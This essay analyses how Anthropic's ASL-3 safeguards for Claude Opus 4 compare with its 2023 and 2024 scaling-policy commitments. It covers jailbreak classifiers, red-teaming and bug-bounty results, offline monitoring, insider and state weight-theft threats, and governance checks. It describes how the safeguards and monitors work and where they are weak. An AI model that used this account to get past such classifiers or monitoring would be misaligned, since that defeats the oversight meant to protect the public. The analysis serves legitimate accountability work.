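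The limit also depends on whether the time to catastrophe is measured to the attack or to the point when the attacker no longer needs the model. A repair can't take back answers that the attacker has already saved. In Anthropic's trials, novices produced their plans in about two days. If the danger lies in getting such a plan, the limit would be one day. To meet that limit, Anthropic would have had to speed up the release of new classifiers, which sometimes took days, rather than the retraining.

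To apply the rule, Anthropic would have needed to estimate the shortest realistic time to catastrophe and set a deadline based on it. It may have done so internally, but the public reports give only typical repair times.

### Vetted users and other laboratories

Both versions of the policy allow trusted customers access with fewer safeguards, but the 2023 conditions were stricter. The 2023 version allowed such access only in limited cases, for organisations that committed to "strong, well defined, and thoroughly vetted security and internal controls". In May 2025, Anthropic said that it checked for "basic security measures", which is a weaker standard. It may have demanded more in practice, since the deployment safeguards report also mentions security requirements for trusted users.

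Version 1.0 also committed Anthropic to a process for telling other laboratories about red-teaming results, national security threats and signs of autonomous replication. Version 2.2 doesn't include this requirement in its ASL-3 criteria. Sharing red-teaming results is useful because a technique that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. In the activation report, Anthropic said it had shared what it learned through the Frontier Model Forum, but it didn't say whether that included the jailbreaks from its bug bounty. It also gave other companies some red-teaming results by publishing the two reports.

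### What a state would have to spend

The change with the largest consequences for security is in how the standard treats state attackers. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised security that would make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights and prevent states from stealing them "without significant expense". By version 2.2, state programmes that specifically target Anthropic were out of scope. In the changelog, Anthropic describes this part of the 2024 rewrite as having "clarified" which attackers the standard covers.

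In September 2023, Anthropic promised only that theft would cost a state a significant amount, not that it would be prevented, and it didn't define that amount. A sum that would ruin a criminal gang could be trivial for an intelligence service. Version 1.0 already excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, so that part of the 2025 exclusion wasn't new.

Under version 2.2, as under the 2023 policy, Anthropic should be able to stop state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, such as sending the same malicious email to thousands of companies. Neither version requires it to stop a state that spends a fortune on a new chain of software exploits, since Anthropic accepted in the 2023 policy that such an attack might succeed.

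The two versions differ on cheap, targeted attacks. A state might bribe one employee or send one engineer a carefully written email, at negligible cost to itself. Anthropic promised in 2023 that such an attack would not succeed, but in 2025 it didn't have to show this, because the attack specifically targets the company.

Anthropic excluded these attackers because it doesn't expect the model to help them meaningfully. That reasoning is sound if the concern is a state using Claude to design a biological weapon, since states that want such weapons can hire biologists. But version 1.0 was also concerned with theft by a "careless actor", and a state could leak the weights or pass them to a group that needs the help.

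The ASL-3 controls may still have made theft expensive for a state, since two-party control and limits on outbound data would hinder any thief. But Anthropic no longer claimed this, and in February 2026 it said that most attackers, except state-backed ones, would find the weights difficult to steal. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of the policy recommends some stronger mitigations, including RAND Security Level 4, for the whole industry.

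### Training secrets, query limits and the missing list

Anthropic's 2023 security commitments covered training secrets as well as model weights. It promised to share training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, only with staff who needed to know them. Someone who learned them could build a dangerous model without stealing one. Anthropic had begun doing this by September 2023, but full restrictions on access to code remained a goal to reach before ASL-3.

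Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it reached that goal. In the activation report, Anthropic wrote that the ASL-3 Security Standard focuses on the weights and that its wider security programme protects other intellectual property. It also described giving each role only the access it needs. That is consistent with the 2023 promise, but Anthropic didn't say whether this covered training techniques.

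Version 1.0 also required a limit on the number of inferences, or answers from the model, for each set of credentials. It doesn't state the purpose, but the policy elsewhere mentions distillation, which means training an imitation of a model on a large number of its answers. Neither of the 2025 reports presents such a limit as an ASL-3 control. Anthropic may well have had one for commercial reasons, but it would have done little against the threat Anthropic cared about most, a novice who needs only dozens of answers. A limit low enough to stop that novice would make Claude useless to most customers.

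Anthropic had much of the rest in place by 2025. It reported allowing only approved software on employees' computers, signing software cryptographically, requiring more than one person's approval and setting decoys for intruders, all of which appear in version 1.0's eight security themes. One theme still looked unfinished in February 2026. The 2023 policy says staff should reach the weights through managed interfaces rather than by downloading them, but a system that would keep staff from handling raw weights was then only a candidate for a research project.

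Anthropic had promised to replace these summaries with a fuller list of the ASL-3 measures it had implemented, once RAND published a report on securing model weights. The report came out in late May 2024. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post about version 2.0, wrote that the list "never appeared".

This is still largely true, although Anthropic has published two partial substitutes. In October 2024, it described 17 areas of planned security controls, but it called the plans non-binding, and the list it had promised was of measures already in place. The activation report covers implemented measures. It explains four in some detail, summarises others "for reasons of space", and says that they belong to a set of more than 100. Lack of space is a weak reason to leave out a list that Anthropic had promised. The risk of helping attackers is a better reason, but Anthropic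 knew about that risk when it promised the list.

### Security before training

Version 1.0 required ASL-3 security before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, not just before releasing one, because thieves can steal an unreleased model. To know when to stop training, Anthropic planned to test for warning signs after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as added computing power. It aimed to set the warning line low enough that a model that had just reached it would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous.

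If a model fell just short of the warning line, Anthropic planned to test it again at four times the effective compute, before it reached the danger point at six times. If the model then crossed the line and the security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

This system no longer existed when Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one area hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold margin and its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. Version 2.0 dropped the margin. Opus 4 therefore had no threshold of the 2023 kind, so the old rule can't be applied to it exactly.

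Anthropic kept a rule about pausing in version 2.2. If a model needs ASL-3 security that isn't ready, Anthropic won't train other models that are equally or more capable. This works well for later models, because Anthropic can compare them with the model that triggered the rule. It is less useful for the first model to need ASL-3, Claude Opus 4, which had no such predecessor. For that model, Anthropic relied on testing and on upgrading its security promptly, with temporary measures if necessary.

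Anthropic published none of the three dates needed to judge whether it followed the spirit of the 2023 rule: when its tests could no longer rule out the danger, when the security controls took effect, and when training ended. It had started some of the security measures by September 2023 and said in October 2024 that many of the planned controls were already in place, so the rest may have been ready in time. But Greenblatt suspected that the protections hadn't met the wording that was in force until eight days before launch.

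### The promise to define ASL-4

Version 1.0 defined only the levels Anthropic expected to need soon. To avoid reaching a level that had no rules, Anthropic promised to keep its definitions one level ahead of its models. Before it trained an ASL-3 model, it would define the capabilities that required ASL-4 and develop tests for their warning signs.

Anthropic had met part of this commitment by the launch of Claude Opus 4. On 31 March 2025, 52 days before the release, it had published two higher thresholds, one for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4, so it must have had some way to test for that. But the policy contains no warning-sign tests for these thresholds, and it leaves the ASL-4 safeguards for weapons to "a future update".

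Garrison Lovely criticised the company for this on launch day in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After he published the article, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also included the warning-sign tests.

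A commenter on his article wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its promise, since it had never determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. This defence is weak under version 1.0, which set the deadline for when the warning signs appeared. Under that version, Anthropic also could not resume training a model that was merely close to the next level until it had defined that level.

Anthropic explained its decision in the changelog for version 2.1, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in neat levels, so having to define the next level each time would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The requirement to define the next level may have disappeared earlier, since a participant in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* had already noticed that it seemed to be missing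 from version 2.0. If so, Anthropic took more than five months to explain the change.

A model might be far more dangerous in biology than in AI research, which is a sound reason not to group the thresholds into levels. But Anthropic could have dropped the groups and kept the deadline. Under version 2.2, it must describe the safeguards for a threshold only before it trains or deploys a model that reaches that threshold. In 2023, it had planned to begin one level earlier. It had expected ASL-4 security to require new research and several years of planning, which was a good reason to start early.

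### Did the 2023 text still bind Anthropic?

Anthropic did not formally break its September 2023 commitments by changing them. It wrote in version 1.0 that it would revise the policy, including its existing levels and safety measures. Under that version, the board had to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help hold it accountable, and Anthropic had to publish the change before it took effect. When Lovely asked what a commitment means if the company can walk it back, Anthropic's spokesperson cited this kind of process and denied that the company could change the policy "at any time".

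Most of the 2023 promises also hadn't come due when version 2.0 replaced them, because they applied to ASL-3 models and Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3 seven months later. The main exception is the fuller list of security measures. RAND's report came out more than four months before version 2.0, so Anthropic should arguably have published the list while version 1.0 was still in force, though it had set no deadline.

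Anthropic reviewed its compliance with version 1.0 in October 2024 and reported four shortfalls, all related to testing, including a round of evaluations finished three days late. It didn't mention the list. Anthropic was clearly taking the text seriously if it reported a three-day delay, which makes the omission harder to understand.

Whether Anthropic should have changed the promises is more debatable. It said it wanted requirements that focus on outcomes so it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant first regretted the loss of specific security commitments, then decided the change was right. They reasoned that nobody knows in advance which measures will work best, so a company that commits to a list may waste resources. Another thought the new security standard was clearer about which attackers it covered.

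The limit on inferences supports the case for flexibility, because it would have heavily burdened customers and done little against the threat that most concerned Anthropic. The case is weaker for the 30-day logs, which Anthropic later brought back, and for protection against states, where Anthropic lowered its goal as well as changing how it would meet it.

In Version 1.0, Anthropic also wrote that most updates would be incremental, and that it could imagine a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. It didn't rule out other large changes, but someone who relied on the policy in 2023 could fairly have expected them to be rare.

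The promise to pause lasted longer than most of the others. According to GovAI, Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, arguing that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* objected that Anthropic employees had never described the policy to them that way. The commenter said employees had at most told them that the company would revise the policy as it learned what an effective one looks like.

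## How do the gaps compare with the policy and plans of October 2024?

Anthropic judged its May 2025 safeguards by criteria that dated from version 2.0 of its policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024. The same day, the company published a description of the ASL-3 safeguards it planned to build. The criteria were binding, but Anthropic had to argue for itself what would satisfy them. The plans were much more specific, and Anthropic labelled them non-binding.

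### From lists to criteria

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic had mostly promised particular measures. In version 2.0, it set separate targets for ASL-3 deployment and security and listed the criteria it would have to show it had met, seven for deployment and four for security.

This was modeled on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of hazardous systems such as nuclear plants write safety cases. Anthropic has to put its argument in a Safeguards Report, which describes the measures, makes "an affirmative case" that they meet the standard, and recommends whether to release the model.

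Anthropic wanted to adapt its safeguards as it learned more, and its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) adds a lesson from the policy's first year. The company had overrun one testing deadline by three days and used the time to improve the tests. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

That example is about a testing schedule, though. No model had yet needed ASL-3, so Anthropic had no experience of the 2023 safeguards hindering its work. Anthropic also concluded from the first year that it needed to track its own compliance better, but criteria make that harder.

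### Easier to adapt, harder to check

The newer rule on keeping logs is harder for outsiders to check. They could compare the old 30-day requirement with how long Anthropic kept a customer's conversations. The newer rule calls for "necessary" retention, so they would first have to establish what was necessary, and Anthropic has most of the information needed to do that.

Criteria also let the company change a safeguard without changing the policy. For example, Anthropic didn't need an amendment to give offline monitoring less priority, because no criterion specifically required it. Dropping a measure that the policy required would have taken a board vote and an entry in the public changelog. This flexibility is useful if the monitoring wasn't worth the effort, but it gives outsiders less warning of changes.

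In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, described the new deployment standard as "more meta". He thought this was acceptable because it is hard to know in advance which measures will be needed and how to verify them. But he thought the policy now failed the "LeCun test". A policy passes if it would be enough for other companies to adopt the same text, even a company run by someone like Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Such a company could easily find its own arguments convincing, so Stein-Perlman concluded that procedural checks had become very important, and he would have liked strong outside auditing.

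This is awkward for Anthropic because it wanted the policy to be "exportable", a model for the rest of the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added a section on external review.

Readers disagreed about how much Anthropic had weakened the standard. Someone from SaferAI called the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one. Someone who replied agreed about deployment, saying the new standard "doesn't feel very meaningful", but found both versions of the security standard vague. The participant who found version 2.0 clearer about which attackers to stop still accepted that its guidance on auditing was too imprecise to pass the LeCun test.

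### A "compelling case" that stayed internal

Anthropic published almost none of the compelling case that the threat modelling criterion requires. In the deployment safeguards report, Anthropic addresses this criterion with one line saying that the details are internal only, and the matching table in the activation report lists only "Expert engagements". Consulting experts is a good way to build a case, but readers can't see the case from these two entries, which a company that had done very little threat modelling could also have published.

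Anthropic has a strong reply, because it never promised in the policy to make this case in public. Version 2.0 commits Anthropic to publishing key information without sensitive details, and to showing a minimally redacted version of its reports to some of its staff. Anthropic also warned in that version that it would treat its list of worrying weapons capabilities as sensitive, though it planned to share the list with government AI Safety Institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Withholding the threat models was therefore consistent with the policy.

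But Anthropic could have said more without revealing any threats. For the security half of the standard, it said it consults outside partners to check that its threat models are comprehensive. For the deployment half, it named its advisers and reported one of their general conclusions, but didn't say whether they had reviewed the finished map or thought anything was missing. A sentence on that would have given readers some reason to believe the case was compelling.

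### "Highly unlikely", on a different system

The red-teaming criterion is the most demanding of the seven, because Anthropic must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help. Anthropic ran its most detailed human tests on earlier classifiers.

Even on the earlier system, the result depends on whether the criterion applies to each attacker separately or to all of them together. In the public challenge, four of the 339 people who got past the first question got past all eight, or about 1.2%. For one attacker, that could reasonably count as highly unlikely. But if 100 independent attackers each had that chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 69%. Real attackers would have different odds from the people in the challenge, so this figure is only illustrative. The criterion refers to "threat actors" in the plural,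 which leaves unclear which reading is intended.

Anthropic can answer that the criterion doesn't prescribe a particular test. It says in a footnote that it deliberately set no number of hours, level of access or pass mark, because the right pass mark depends on factors such as the quality of its monitoring and how fast it can respond to jailbreaks. On this view, the earlier trials were only part of the evidence, alongside the automated tests of the release candidate and the bug bounty. Anthropic can also point to the word "consistently", since an occasional degraded answer wouldn't count.

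This is a fair reading, and it makes the red-teaming criterion much easier to satisfy. But if the same footnote justifies a lower pass mark when monitoring is good, it should also require a higher one when monitoring is poor. Anthropic didn't announce a stricter standard for red-teaming when it gave its offline monitors less priority.

The evidence public in May 2025 included no figures from human testers on the launch system, so it supports a weaker claim than the criterion requires.

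### Evidence specified in advance

The monitoring criterion requires Anthropic to define a process for reviewing how well the system performs and to "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show the system is operating within the accepted range of risk. Its reassessment plan clearly meets the first requirement.

The second part is more doubtful. The activation report matches this criterion to offline monitoring, the bug bounty and threat intelligence. These are ways of collecting evidence, and they don't define what the evidence would have to show. The estimate that public universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in five to ten, or less often, could have defined this. But Anthropic presented it as an expectation, and said only that it would consider costly remedies if jailbreaks were available "far more frequently".

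Anthropic could easily have turned the estimate into a test by setting thresholds. Over a 90-day quarter, one day in ten is nine days and one in five is 18. Anthropic could have accepted up to nine days, required a review for anything between nine and 18, and treated more than 18 as outside the accepted range. Without such thresholds, nobody can say whether 25 days would be "far more" than expected.

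Anthropic might reply that evidence doesn't have to be numerical. The criterion's examples are mostly processes, such as monitoring responses to bounties and analysing past traffic, and Anthropic's plan includes both. Anthropic also removed some preliminary analyses from the public report, and these may have contained thresholds. It had little experience of running these classifiers on a real product, so any threshold it chose in May 2025 could have been badly wrong.

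The last point is a good reason to make a threshold provisional, but not to omit one. Anthropic had the same lack of experience when it estimated how often jailbreaks would be available, and it still published that estimate. It could have revised a threshold at the yearly review. Specifying evidence in advance is meant to stop a company from deciding that a result is acceptable after seeing it, and a list of factors to watch doesn't do that.

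### "Equivalent levels of assurance"

The October 2024 policy requires Anthropic to "demonstrate" that other controls give equivalent assurance for customers with exemptions. It says these could include vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and procedures for responding to incidents. The May 2025 reports mention something close to each except log retention.

The criterion's wording is only that the controls "could include" these five, so Anthropic could argue that leaving one out isn't a failure. Anthropic also roughly compared the two kinds of access, since it expected public jailbreaks to be rare and judged abuse of an exemption unlikely.

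That reply is convincing about the design of the controls but less convincing on the word "demonstrate", because Anthropic described the controls and reported no test of them. Anthropic could have submitted a fake application to see whether its staff would approve it, or used an exempt customer's key suspiciously to see whether its monitors detected it. It planned a similar test of its offline monitors, using bug bounty traffic.

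Anthropic also seems to have widened the purpose of exemptions. In its October 2024 plans, it gave safety testing as its example of when it might adjust the safeguards, and said it would judge partners by their trustworthiness and "the beneficial nature of their use-case". By May 2025, it was offering exemptions for legitimate business needs. Its published description of the vetting doesn't include an assessment of how beneficial the work is, though staff may well make one.

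The remaining criteria are less of a problem for Anthropic, apart from the doubts about how quickly it would discover a jailbreak. It had several layers of defence. For partners' environments, the policy only requires Anthropic to document how the models will meet the other criteria, and Anthropic says it has done so.

### The security target stayed the same

The Security Standard changed between versions 2.0 and 2.2, but not in its main text. Section 4.2 of both versions requires Anthropic to evaluate whether its measures make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The lists of attackers in and out of scope and the four criteria are also the same.

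The change is in the footnote on insiders. In 2024, Anthropic promised controls that would "mitigate most insider risk". The corresponding promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covers only "basic insider risk".

Anthropic didn't update the summary at the front of the policy to match, and in both versions it describes the goal as being highly protected against "non-state attackers". A researcher who steals the weights for money, without government involvement, is a non-state attacker, so the summary of version 2.2 still appears to commit Anthropic to protecting against someone the footnote excludes. The detailed standard presumably takes precedence over the summary, but a reader who stops after the first two pages will think the commitment is stronger than it is.

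The security criteria are also less focused on outcomes than Anthropic implied when it called the new requirements "more outcome-focused". That description is partly true for deployment, because the red-teaming criterion requires Anthropic to demonstrate that attackers are likely to fail. The security criteria have no equivalent requirement. They require Anthropic to model the threats, align with established frameworks, develop plans for audits and document its partners' arrangements. A company could do all of this competently and still have weights that are fairly easy to steal.

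This helps explain why the security gaps Anthropic acknowledged are hard to treat as failures to meet the policy. Unresolved exceptions and preliminary limits on outbound data don't clearly breach any of the four criteria. They do bear on whether Anthropic met the target of being "highly protected", but the policy doesn't say how to measure that.

The expectation that roughly 5–10% of employees will work on security is an exception because it contains a number. Anthropic met it in May 2025, with 5.2%. But a participant in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quoted a May 2024 statement in which Anthropic said that around 8% of its employees were working on security-adjacent areas and that it expected the share to grow. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the share fell by about a third in the year before it activated ASL-3.

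Anthropic's security staff could have grown in number even as their share of employees fell. For example, a company that grew from 500 to 1,000 employees while its security share fell from 8% to 5.2% would have gone from 40 security staff to 52. But security would have grown much more slowly than the rest of the company, and each security employee would have had more colleagues, devices and systems to protect.

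### The deployment plans

Stein-Perlman liked that Anthropic had published its plans. He argued that a company that won't commit to specific measures should at least share what it intends to do, and he tentatively thought the planned safeguards looked good. Outsiders can also compare the plans with the results, which they mostly can't do with the criteria.

Anthropic planned four layers of protection for deployment: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of completed conversations, and rapid response to jailbreaks. All four appear in the May 2025 reports, with recognisably the same designs. For example, the plan already described a classifier that updates its score as the model writes each token.

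Some parts of the October 2024 plans are missing from the 2025 reports or narrower in them. Anthropic designed the safeguards with all four kinds of CBRN weapon in mind, but the classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch. It also planned procedures for referring difficult cases to human reviewers but didn't describe them in either report. For the slower monitoring, it suggested that a small model could scan everything using little compute and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Anthropic didn't say in the 2025 reports whether the monitors worked this way, but its researchers later used the same idea in the two-stage real-time classifiers they described in January 2026.

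Anthropic also did more than it had planned by paying outside firms to watch forums and black markets for information about jailbreaks. In its October description, it had mentioned a bug bounty as a source of such information, but not these firms.

### The security plans

The table compares the security plans, which cover 17 areas, with the activation report. "In part" means that Anthropic reported some of what it had planned in that area.

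| Planned in October 2024 | Mentioned in May 2025 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance levels and separate compartments for sensitive assets | Access by role, segmented networks | In part |
| Research tools that don't need direct access to weights | Nothing specific | Not mentioned |
| Inventory of all software | Nothing specific | Not mentioned |
| Checks on outside software | Dependency scanning, package verification | Reported |
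| Proof of where software packages come from | Signature checks in the build process | Reported |
| Only approved programs on devices | Allowlisting | Reported |
| Prompt security updates for devices | Device health monitoring | In part |
| Hardware from vetted sources | Restricted list of vendors | Reported |
| Executive Risk Council | Nothing | Not mentioned |
| No persistent, high-privilege access to weights | Temporary access with a second person's approval | In part |
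| Infrastructure defined in code and reviewed by security staff | Security review of changes | In part |
| Cloud security standards and regular audits | Configuration standards | In part |
| Outside red-teamers and penetration testers | Both | Reported |
| Central storage and analysis of logs | Central logging with automated analysis | Reported |
| Monitoring of access to weights | Monitoring of access to critical assets | Reported |
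| Decoys, including fake weights | Decoys | Reported |
| Office security, with sweeps for listening devices | Layered office security, guest management | In part |

Anthropic reported on eight of the 17 areas fairly fully, six in part, and three not at all. These counts measure disclosure, so a gap in the table does not show that a safeguard was missing. Anthropic published only a selection of its controls in May 2025, and the activation report concentrates on what was new for ASL-3, so it might omit measures that Anthropic had finished earlier.

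The activation report's omission of a planned measure is only weak evidence that Anthropic dropped it. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic planned to sweep regularly for listening devices with specialised equipment, and to do extra sweeps after particular events or threats. The report doesn't mention these sweeps, but its list of attack routes includes someone breaking into an office to plant a surveillance device, so Anthropic was clearly still considering that threat. It may have been carrying out the sweeps and seen no reason to disclose them to potential intruders.

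The Executive Risk Council was meant to oversee the security programme with the backing of senior management, and to regularly review whether it met Anthropic's obligations. In May 2025, Anthropic described risk assessments and a process for acting on audit findings, which such a council might supervise, but it didn't name a body responsible for them. A council could be useful for managing the exceptions Anthropic was still trying to reduce, because someone senior has to decide which of them the company can tolerate and for how long. The report doesn't say whether the council existed, under that name or another.

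In October 2024, Anthropic planned to remove persistent access to the weights at the high-privilege level. The temporary permissions granted under two-party control suggest that it had done so by May 2025. But version 2.2 of the policy still defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has "persistent access" to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them.

If nobody had persistent access any more, the first half of that definition was unnecessary. Anthropic may have included it only to be thorough, or some engineers may have had permanent access to machines that run the models but not to the weight files. The removal may also have been incomplete. The public documents don't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters because two-party control can't stop someone who doesn't need to request access.

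Anthropic had probably not finished the planned research tools by May 2025, because an interface that would keep staff from handling raw weights was still a candidate project in February 2026.

The most striking difference is that none of the 17 areas in the October plans includes limits on outbound data, which Anthropic put first among its new measures seven months later. The plans concentrate on keeping attackers away from the weights and detecting them if they get close. Anthropic may already have been working on the limits and left them out because they were sensitive. If it started only afterwards, it had at most seven months to build an experimental control, which would explain why the limits were still preliminary at launch.

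This is probably the best example in favour of Anthropic's move away from lists. If the October plans had been binding, the security team might have spent those months completing all 17 areas instead of building something potentially more useful. But a binding list only sets a minimum, so Anthropic could have committed to the measures it was sure of and still added others.

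## Who judged the safeguards sufficient, and who could check?

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the ASL-3 safeguards were sufficient. They had to inform the board, but neither the board nor anyone outside the company had to approve the decision. Outsiders could check parts of the case for the deployment safeguards, but very little of the case for the security safeguards. Anthropic replaced the procedure in February 2026, before the first annual re-approval was due.

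### How the decision worked

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set out five steps:

1. The company writes a Safeguards Report for each standard.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read it and make the "ultimate determination".
3. The company asks for feedback from inside and outside.
4. If the two executives decide to go ahead, they share the decision, the report and the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before moving forward.
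5. The company revisits and re-approves the safeguards at least once a year.

Feedback is a limited check because its main stated purpose is to improve the company's future methods. The two executives will "likely" ask for feedback before deciding on "high-stakes issues". The first use of ASL-3 was surely such an issue, but Anthropic doesn't say in either May 2025 report whether anyone outside the company read the full argument before launch, or what they thought of it.

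Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy, but the company only has to notify it of a decision that the policy has been met. In May 2025, the board could therefore vote on which insiders to exclude from the Security Standard, but not on whether the weights were safe from everyone else. The policy also sets no minimum time between notifying the board and releasing the model, so the directors could receive a long technical report the day before a launch.

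The Responsible Scaling Officer has even more overlapping roles. The officer proposes changes to the policy, oversees its implementation, approves releases and receives reports of noncompliance. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of the officer or the chief executive. The two people who applied the standard therefore also had final authority over what "robust" meant. If Anthropic followed its rules for amending the policy, they had also proposed the narrower protection against insiders.

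Giving one person this much responsibility makes sense because a single officer can see how the safeguards fit together and is clearly accountable if they fail. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, and complaints about the officer can go to the board. But an employee who thinks the company has misread its own standard is disputing a judgement the officer is entitled to make, so the employee will find it hard to call the misreading noncompliance.

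### If the safeguards had fallen short

If the two executives had found the safeguards insufficient, Anthropic would have had to restrict the model until it fixed the problem. The policy lets it use interim measures first, if they give "the same level of assurance" as the standard. The same two executives approve these measures, and the board and the Trust see the plan. If several measures would be safe enough, Anthropic chooses the one that changes least for customers.

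If the executives had decided that red-teaming results from earlier classifiers were not enough to judge the deployment safeguards sufficient, Anthropic could have blocked a wide range of biology questions, made its automated monitoring more sensitive, or sent biology questions to a weaker model. These changes would have annoyed biologists, but most customers would hardly have noticed.

A finding that the security safeguards were insufficient would have been far more disruptive. The policy's example of an interim measure is to store the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network, which suits a model in storage better than one in constant use by customers. Anthropic might have found another measure, but it might also have had to postpone the launch.

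If Anthropic had not met the Security Standard, it would also have been barred from training equally or more capable models. Meeting that standard was enough to let training continue, even if the deployment safeguards weren't ready. Much of the company's future work therefore depended on the security decision, for which it published the least evidence.

If no interim measure was adequate, the policy required Anthropic to withdraw the model from customers and replace it with one below the threshold or, for a security failure, to delete the weights. Anthropic expected to need these steps rarely. Deleting the weights would mean losing an expensive training run, which gives executives a strong reason to conclude that a gap is acceptable. That incentive does not show that they judged badly in May 2025.

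### What outsiders could check at launch

In the activation report and the deployment safeguards report, Anthropic mentions many outside organisations, but their involvement proves less than the number suggests.

| Evidence | Outsiders involved | What the public could check |
|---|---|---|
| Argument that the deployment safeguards suffice | None identified as reviewers of the whole case | The reasoning, without the threat models or the documents on partners' environments |
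| Threat modelling for deployment | Deloitte, SecureBio, experts at a Frontier Model Forum workshop | Who advised, but not their view of the finished threat models |
| Red-teaming and bug bounty | Invited researchers, through HackerOne | Detailed results for earlier classifiers, and a brief summary for those at launch |
| Security certifications | Certification auditors | Which certifications Anthropic held, but not whether the auditors covered the new ASL-3 controls |
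| Audit of the initial ASL-3 security design | Unnamed third parties | Only that they made "important suggestions" |

Deloitte and SecureBio's involvement makes the threat models somewhat more credible, because both would risk their reputations by helping with careless work. But contributing to a document doesn't mean agreeing with its conclusion, and neither report includes a statement from an outside expert that the safeguards are sufficient.

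Outsiders can test the deployment safeguards more easily than the security controls. Anyone with an account can try to get past the classifiers and publish a jailbreak that works. Outsiders can prove the safeguards weak this way, but they can't easily prove them strong, because they don't know which questions Anthropic considers dangerous, and a week of failed attempts is little evidence of what a better attacker could do. The equivalent test of the security controls is an attempt to steal the model weights, which only people Anthropic has hired can legally make.

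Anthropic also made two commitments that involve outside bodies but don't have them test the safeguards. It would notify a relevant part of the US government if a model required more than ASL-2 protection, though this gives officials no say. It would also commission a third party, about once a year, to review whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a Safeguards Report existed and that the board had received it, but under the policy the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass with a badly argued report.

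Independent analysts have mostly examined other parts of the process. Epoch AI looked at the biology tests that led to the activation, Greenblatt and Habryka disputed what the Security Standard covered, and GovAI analysed version 3.0 of the policy. This work helps check Anthropic's reasoning and wording, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. In its Transparency Hub in August 2025, Anthropic wrote that it consults outside experts to make sure it identifies risks well, and that it has worked with various independent organisations on evaluations. This describes its practice only in general terms, and evaluating what a model can do doesn't establish whether its safeguards are sufficient.

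### The annual re-approval

A re-approval after one year would have been a good test of the gaps Anthropic had acknowledged. The two executives would have had to look at each safeguard again, with a year of evidence, and affirm its "suitability and sound implementation". Claude Opus 4 came out on 22 May 2025, so the re-approval would have been due by about 22 May 2026.

Anthropic dropped the requirement 87 days before that date, when version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, doesn't require annual re-approval either. Anthropic may still have done a re-approval. As of 26 May 2026, four days after the anniversary, its public log of policy updates didn't list one, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because the old policy never required an announcement.

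Anthropic had promised the yearly reassessment separately, in the deployment safeguards report, so adopting a new policy doesn't obviously cancel that promise. But the reassessment was to follow the procedure in version 2.2, and the new policy removed that procedure.

Anthropic largely did the work for the deployment safeguards anyway. In its February 2026 Risk Report, three months before the old deadline, it reassessed the same routes to misuse and revised some of its judgements. The report's short appendix on security was far from a new argument that the weights were "highly protected".

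The change also spared Anthropic from having to assess two awkward matters against the seven criteria of the Deployment Standard. Under version 2.2, it would have had to explain how it still met the monitoring criterion after giving offline monitoring less priority. It would also have had to affirm that its classifiers were soundly implemented, about a month after the eleven-month lapse on its human-feedback platforms ended. Anthropic still addressed both matters in its 2026 Risk Reports.

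### Anthropic's own verdict on ASL-3

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, it judged its experience with ASL-3 mostly a success. It wrote that the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, that implementing the standard "did prove feasible", and that the costs to the company had been reasonable. It added that some other companies had since introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. It also called the May 2025 Safeguards Report a "proto-Risk Report" and said writing it had helped both internal understanding and public communication.

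These are mainly claims about feasibility, and a standard can be feasible because the company interprets it as requiring little. The announcement gives no new evidence of how well the safeguards stopped attackers.

Anthropic was less satisfied with the effect on governments and competitors. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade them to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which they passed most of the quick biology tests but nobody could show that the danger was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to resolve this uncertainty, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It concluded that it had only a weak case for others to act because it was uncertain about the danger itself.

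Anthropic also considered defining the higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, so that they were easy to meet, but rejected the idea because it thought this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. Greenblatt had suspected Anthropic of something similar at ASL-3, when it narrowed the insider requirement just before launch. Anthropic doesn't discuss that amendment in its assessment.

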